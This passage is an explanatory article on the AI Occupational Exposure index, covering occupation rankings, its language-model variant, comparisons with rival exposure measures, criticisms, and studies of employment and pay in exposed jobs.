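Securities and investment firms ranked as the most exposed industry, followed by accounting, insurance funds and legal services. Crop-support services were the least exposed, and building services came next. Cities generally scored higher than rural areas, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area and along the coast from Boston to Washington. Iowa is mostly rural but had a number of fairly exposed counties.

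### The most and least exposed occupations

Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries had the highest scores in 2021. Dancers had the lowest, followed by fitness trainers, painters' and plasterers' helpers, and workers who install reinforcing steel. Most of the top 20 are office jobs that need a degree, and most of the bottom 20 are physically demanding.

Cognitive abilities account for most of the difference in exposure between occupations. Felten and colleagues compared surgeons with slaughterers, who also need steady hands and fine finger control. Slaughterers were the tenth least exposed occupation because their job requires far less reasoning and problem-solving. Sensory abilities matter too. Cognitive abilities make up 80% of the abilities that both accountants and mathematical technicians need, yet accountants scored at the 99th percentile and technicians at the 68th. Most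 of the accountants' remaining abilities involve seeing, hearing and speaking, which the survey linked to AI more closely than movement or strength.

### Language modeling and image generation

After ChatGPT appeared, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, adapted the index to language models. They put a weight α_i on each application, so that an ability's score became

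A_j = α_1 x_1j + α_2 x_2j + … + α_10 x_10j.

In the 2021 index, every α equals 1. The new version sets α to 1 for language modeling and 0 for the other nine applications, without changing the rest of the calculation. *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (2023) added a ranking for image generation the following month. The top ten for images below come from Seamans's slides for *Occupational Exposure to AI* (2024). The teachers in the table all work in colleges and universities.

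| Rank | All ten applications | Language modeling | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genetic counselors | Telemarketers | Interior designers |
| 2 | Financial examiners | English teachers | Architects |
| 3 | Actuaries | Foreign language teachers | Chemical engineers |
| 4 | Purchasing agents | History teachers | Art directors |
| 5 | Budget analysts | Law teachers | Astronomers |
| 6 | Judges | Philosophy and religion teachers | Mechanical drafters |
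| 7 | Procurement clerks | Sociology teachers | Mining and geological engineers |
| 8 | Accountants and auditors | Political science teachers | Civil engineers |
| 9 | Mathematicians | Criminal justice teachers | Commercial and industrial designers |
| 10 | Judicial law clerks | Sociologists | Film and video editors |

The language-modeling scores have a correlation of 0.979 with the originals, yet the two top-20 lists share only four occupations. This is possible because scores near the top are close together. On the language list, the top occupation scores 1.93 and the hundredth scores 1.28. Actuaries fell from 3rd to 132nd, but their score of 1.20 is still far above average. The index is therefore better at separating broad groups of jobs than at identifying the single most exposed one.

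Telemarketing also shows why a high score isn't enough to predict what will happen to a job. Felten and colleagues imagined a language model that listens to a call and gives the telemarketer useful prompts, and a bot that makes the call itself. Both uses would count as the same exposure.

Some of the rankings look strange. Computer programmers are 180th for language modeling, between sales engineers and elementary school teachers, although writing code is one of the things language models do best. This is probably because the index is based on general human abilities, such as oral expression, and has no separate entry for code. Air traffic controllers are 15th for image generation, only four places below graphic designers, probably because their job relies on some of the same visual and spatial abilities.

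To see how exposure relates to pay, the researchers matched 708 occupations to 2021 government wage data, sorted them into 20 equal groups by language-modeling score, and plotted each group's average exposure against its pay. Better-paid groups clearly tended to be more exposed, by both mean and median wages. There are plenty of exceptions among individual occupations, such as telemarketing, which tops the list but is poorly paid.

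### Why the 2016 estimate pointed the other way

The low-wage estimate that the National Science and Technology Council passed on in October 2016 came from the Council of Economic Advisers. The White House published the figures that December in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*: 83% for jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31% for those paying $20 to $40, and 4% for those paying more.

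It isn't entirely clear what these percentages measure. The December text describes them as shares of jobs that would come under pressure, but the chart's axis labels them as median probabilities of automation. When the economists first released the 83% figure that February, the Washington Examiner's *White House: Robots are coming for low-wage workers' jobs* (2016) treated it as a probability, which is probably right. Either way, the risk falls steeply as pay rises.

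The economists took their numbers from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who had asked AI experts which occupations technology could feasibly take over within a decade or two. The index instead measures how much an occupation's work overlaps with what AI can do. A lawyer can therefore score high on exposure but low on replacement if AI drafts the contracts and clients still pay for the lawyer's judgment.

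The two measures also treat the same features of a job in opposite ways. Frey and Osborne regarded creativity and social intelligence as obstacles to automation, whereas in the index, reasoning and communication make a job more exposed. Well-paid jobs tend to need all four, so they score low on Frey and Osborne's measure and high on the index.

Another difference is the treatment of robots. Frey and Osborne included mobile robotics, and the White House expected self-driving vehicles to affect drivers sooner than robots would affect housecleaners. The 2021 index covers image recognition but not driving, so although truck transportation is among its 20 least exposed industries, that ranking is weak evidence that truckers are safe from self-driving trucks.

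The 2016 estimate is outdated in one respect. The December report assumed that AI could not replicate "social or general intelligence, creativity, or human judgment", but language models have made those abilities a much weaker protection for well-paid work. The index doesn't support the opposite forecast either, that well-paid workers will lose their jobs first. In their 2017 draft, Felten and colleagues answered "no" when asking whether AI would take all the jobs, and expected it to complement more jobs than it replaced. They based that conclusion on the history of automation, because their scores don't distinguish jobs that AI would replace from jobs it would complement.

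## Does the index predict what happens to jobs?

The AIOE compares occupations by how much AI has to do with their work. It does not measure whether AI changes employment or pay. If accountants keep their jobs, for example, that is not evidence about whether they use AI.

### Does a high score mean more contact with AI?

Felten and colleagues defended the 2021 scores partly by noting that the occupations at the top and bottom agreed with earlier research and common sense. They could also explain close comparisons, such as why accountants score higher than mathematical technicians. These checks show that the calculation works as designed, but they aren't independent evidence for the scores, because the explanations rest on the same survey.

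Job advertisements provide a better test. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and two co-authors, used the team's earlier measure alongside two others. Workplaces whose occupations were more exposed to AI later advertised more jobs requiring AI skills. Exposure therefore predicted something employers did, but hiring AI specialists is not the same as existing staff using AI, and the data predate ChatGPT.

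Most later indices rank occupations similarly to the AIOE. Engberg, Görg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Unboxed and Jobs*, built the dynamic index DAIOE from AI's yearly results on benchmarks. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) scores how far AI agents could take over whole workflows, and *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) scores individual workers by their activities. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada (2025), in *AI-OCI*, compared the wording of about 19,000 work tasks with descriptions of 338 AI capabilities. The economist Michael Webb compared job descriptions with AI patents. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the AIOE and 0 means none.

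| Index | What it compares with jobs | Correlation with the AIOE |
|---|---|---|
| DAIOE | benchmark results | 0.84 |
| Agentic exposure score | workflows that AI agents could run | 0.84 (ranks) |
| Worker-level index | generative AI's fit with workers' activities | 0.80 (ranks) |
| AI-OCI | descriptions of AI capabilities | 0.62 |
| Webb's index | AI patents | 0.03 |

The high figures are weaker evidence than they seem. DAIOE uses the same general method as the AIOE, and Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada chose their language model partly because its results correlated best with the AIOE. More importantly, Engberg and colleagues found that three broad features of an occupation (its social skills, cognitive abilities and physical abilities) account for 93% of the variation in AIOE scores. Any index that ranks office work above manual work will agree with the AIOE fairly well, so the agreement doesn't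 show that either index can tell one office job from another.

Records of actual use are the most direct check, and researchers have applied them to the main rival measure. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks by whether a language model could help people do them faster. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares those ratings with observed use of Anthropic's models in 756 occupations and finds a correlation of 0.64, which means the ratings account for about 41% of the variation in use. An improved version raised the correlation only to 0.69. The evidence for the AIOE is indirect. The worker-level index has a rank correlation of 0.75 with GPT-4's version of the task ratings and 0.80 with the AIOE, so the AIOE probably also tracks use to some degree. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that one "usage" measure mixes platform activity with theoretical exposure,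 so it cannot serve as separate evidence of adoption.

### Criticisms and proposed repairs

In the 2021 ranking, judges came sixth and credit authorizers, checkers and clerks came fifteenth. Both jobs involve weighing information and making decisions, but a society that lets software approve loans may refuse to let it sentence defendants. The AIOE does not distinguish between the two cases, because it doesn't predict whether AI will replace workers or help them.

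In 2023, researchers at the International Monetary Fund, led by Carlo Pizzinelli, proposed a complementarity-adjusted version of the index, the C-AIOE, which adjusts the original scores for how likely AI is to help in each occupation. They judged this from working conditions, such as face-to-face communication and responsibility for other people's health, and from the education and training a job requires. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado (2024), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, objected that more education doesn't necessarily make AI more helpful, and that the chosen conditions may not capture public resistance to machines making certain decisions.

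Benítez-Rueda and Parrado also asked GPT-4o to estimate how likely AI was to replace each occupation within one year. The estimate was 83% for credit authorizers and 8% for judges. This separates the two jobs, but the numbers are only a language model's estimates. The average for all occupations was 28% within a year of 2024. Taken literally, that was far too high, though Benítez-Rueda and Parrado warned that the scores don't translate directly into job losses.

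Felten and colleagues deliberately kept the index neutral about how AI affects jobs, which suits economists who want to find out what the effect is, whereas the C-AIOE builds in an assumption about it. But a government deciding whom to retrain needs more than a neutral score.

The AIOE's age is another weakness. It predates today's language models, and because its scores are relative, they cannot rise as AI improves. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) also found, in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, that 92 of the AIOE's 774 occupation codes no longer matched the current ones.

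DAIOE deals with this by adding up AI's progress year by year from 2010 to 2023. It also lowers the scores of jobs that need a lot of social skill, by 31% for the most social occupation, on the assumption that people will keep wanting human clergy, chief executives and counselors. Engberg and colleagues chose the size of this discount. In the AIOE, jobs that need more social skill tend to score higher. This difference helps explain why mathematical technicians, who are well below accountants in the AIOE, rank third in DAIOE.

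Felten and colleagues can answer the criticism that the index is old by pointing to their 2023 language-modeling version, which they presented as proof that the method can keep up with new capabilities. Its scores hardly differ from the originals, so the ranking may not be badly out of date. But this similarity also means the method is not very sensitive to which kind of AI is advancing.

A third problem is that people are paid for doing tasks, not for having abilities such as "inductive reasoning". Eloundou and colleagues gave a task full weight if a language model alone could halve the time it takes, and half weight if the model would need extra software. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which eight meet the first condition and six the second, scores (8 + 3) / 20, or 0.55. Unlike an AIOE score, this number can be interpreted without comparing it to the scores of other occupations.

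Task scores also have a weakness, because the tasks in a job depend on each other. When Benítez-Rueda and Parrado asked about every task separately, GPT-4o's average estimate of the likelihood of replacement within five years was 0.56, compared with 0.38 when they asked about whole occupations.

An index based on abilities or tasks doesn't measure whether anyone has adopted the technology. Sartor and colleagues, who applied the AIOE's method to robots, cite research in which models could complete about half of the tasks within reach of language models at average human quality or better, and other research that found AI deeply integrated in only 11% of S&P 500 companies. They therefore call their robotics scores an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. Seamans co-authored both indices, so this is the nearest thing to a reply from the AIOE's own team, and the AIOE is also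 best read as an upper bound.

Finally, the index relies on gig workers' judgments of how AI relates to human abilities. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada criticize it for depending on subjective "expert" judgment, but most respondents had no claim to expertise. Language models are a cheap substitute for human respondents. Benítez-Rueda and Parrado repeated the survey with GPT-4o in place of people and got an index that correlated with the original at 0.99. Sartor and colleagues also used a language model, averaging 20 ratings for each pair of a robot capability and a human ability.

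The 0.99 figure makes it unlikely that careless survey answers distorted the ranking. It doesn't show that the answers are right, because a model trained on public text may reproduce the public's beliefs about AI. Its training data may even include the AIOE, which has been online since 2021.

### Employment and pay in exposed occupations

The team's first study of outcomes, *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2019), used a forerunner of the AIOE. It found that occupations affected by AI had, on average, a small rise in wages and no change in employment. The wage gains came mainly from occupations that need more software skills, and in higher-income occupations both pay and employment rose with AI's impact. This suggests that AI helped people who already had the skills to use it, and that it could widen inequality. The study of job advertisements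 found that exposed workplaces cut back on advertising for non-AI jobs, but it found no detectable effect on employment or wages across whole occupations and industries.

The broadest test of the AIOE itself is *AI and Jobs*, a 2025 paper by Eckhardt and Goldschlag from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organization. It sorts occupations into five equal groups by AIOE score and compares them using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. From 2022 to early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labor force in greater numbers or moving to less exposed occupations either.

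Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the analysis with four other measures: Webb's, two versions of the *GPTs are GPTs* ratings, and one that used an older OpenAI model to rate tasks. The results were broadly similar, but on two of the measures, both based on a language model's ratings, unemployment rose slightly faster among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by about 0.2 and 0.3 points. Whether a small effect appears can therefore depend on which index is used.

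Eckhardt and Goldschlag don't claim their results prove that AI has no effect. Exposed workers are better educated and better paid, and 70% of the least exposed are men, so the groups might have diverged for reasons unrelated to AI. The survey also classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who last worked in a café and can't find an analyst job counts as an unemployed café worker, in a low-exposure occupation. A freeze on hiring beginners could therefore be hard to see in these figures.

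The results for pay differ from those for unemployment. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) uses US earnings data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare how much more people earn for each extra year of schooling or experience in the top and bottom quarters of the AIOE. The paper's theory is that AI makes textbook knowledge easier to get, so schooling should raise pay less, while judgment gained through practice becomes more valuable until it is tied to outdated ways of working.

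Before ChatGPT, an extra year of schooling in the exposed occupations raised pay by 7.5 log points, or a little under 8%. Afterwards, this premium fell by 0.55 points relative to the least exposed occupations. Someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague would see a 30-point pay advantage shrink by about 2.2 points. The pay gain from an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 points for people 25 years in. Added up year by year, this change widens the pay gap between a beginner and a colleague with ten years' experience by a little over 2%.

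These are modest changes, but the design is stronger than a comparison of unemployment rates. The breaks appeared after ChatGPT's release, a placebo test dated to the start of the pandemic showed no effect, and dropping the technology sector made little difference. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also allowed for each occupation's earlier pattern of rewards and got nearly the same results. The AIOE's usual difficulty remains. Its top quarter is largely office work and its bottom quarter largely manual work, so anything else that changed the value of a degree in offices after November 2022 could look like an effect of AI.

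Firm records from Europe also suggest that AI changes the mix of workers more than the number of them. Engberg and colleagues applied DAIOE to Denmark, Portugal and Sweden, using data that in some cases go back to the 1990s. Higher exposure went with lower total employment in Portugal, higher employment in Sweden and no clear change in Denmark. In all three countries, more exposed firms employed more high-skilled office workers. The team's first results linked exposure to fewer blue-collar jobs in Denmark and Portugal, but its later estimates put the average blue-collar effect near zero.

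Recent studies of young workers only partly fit this pattern. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, Stanford, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount had not discernibly fallen. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure.

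The three studies may not count the same jobs as exposed. The Stanford team's first paper on the subject, in 2025, used GPT-4's task ratings and Anthropic's usage records, while Statistics Canada's 2024 exposure estimates used the C-AIOE. Even so, the Canadian result is a useful warning that a fall in hiring in exposed jobs points to AI only if hiring holds up better in other jobs.

### What would count against the index?

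The AIOE index predicts which jobs will come into contact with AI, but not how that contact will affect employment, so total employment can't refute it. Accountants, for example, have a high AIOE score. If their employment fell, AI might be replacing them. If it rose, cheaper accounting might be attracting more clients. If it didn't change, the two effects might have canceled out, or firms might have hardly started using AI. In mid-2025, only about 9% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services.

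The index would have failed at its main purpose if people in high-scoring occupations used AI no more than people in low-scoring ones, even after most firms had adopted AI. The test should compare office jobs with each other, because almost any index can predict that actuaries will use a chatbot more than roofers do. The index already seems to have missed on computer programmers, who rank only modestly for language modeling but are among the heaviest users of language models.

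An index of exposure should also predict where work changes most, in whichever direction. Awuah-Gyasi and Estrada came close to testing this with their own index. They added up changes in pay and employment from 2021 to 2024 and found that some high-scoring occupations, such as fashion designers and marketing managers, had done very well, while others, such as order clerks and medical transcriptionists, had declined. But they picked out only high-scoring occupations, so the result doesn't show that low-scoring ones were steadier. A proper test would compare how widely outcomes vary at each level of exposure. If tasks, hiring and pay changed no more in high-scoring occupations than in low-scoring ones after years of heavy AI use, the AIOE might still measure contact with AI correctly, but it would be a poor guide to where AI changes work most.
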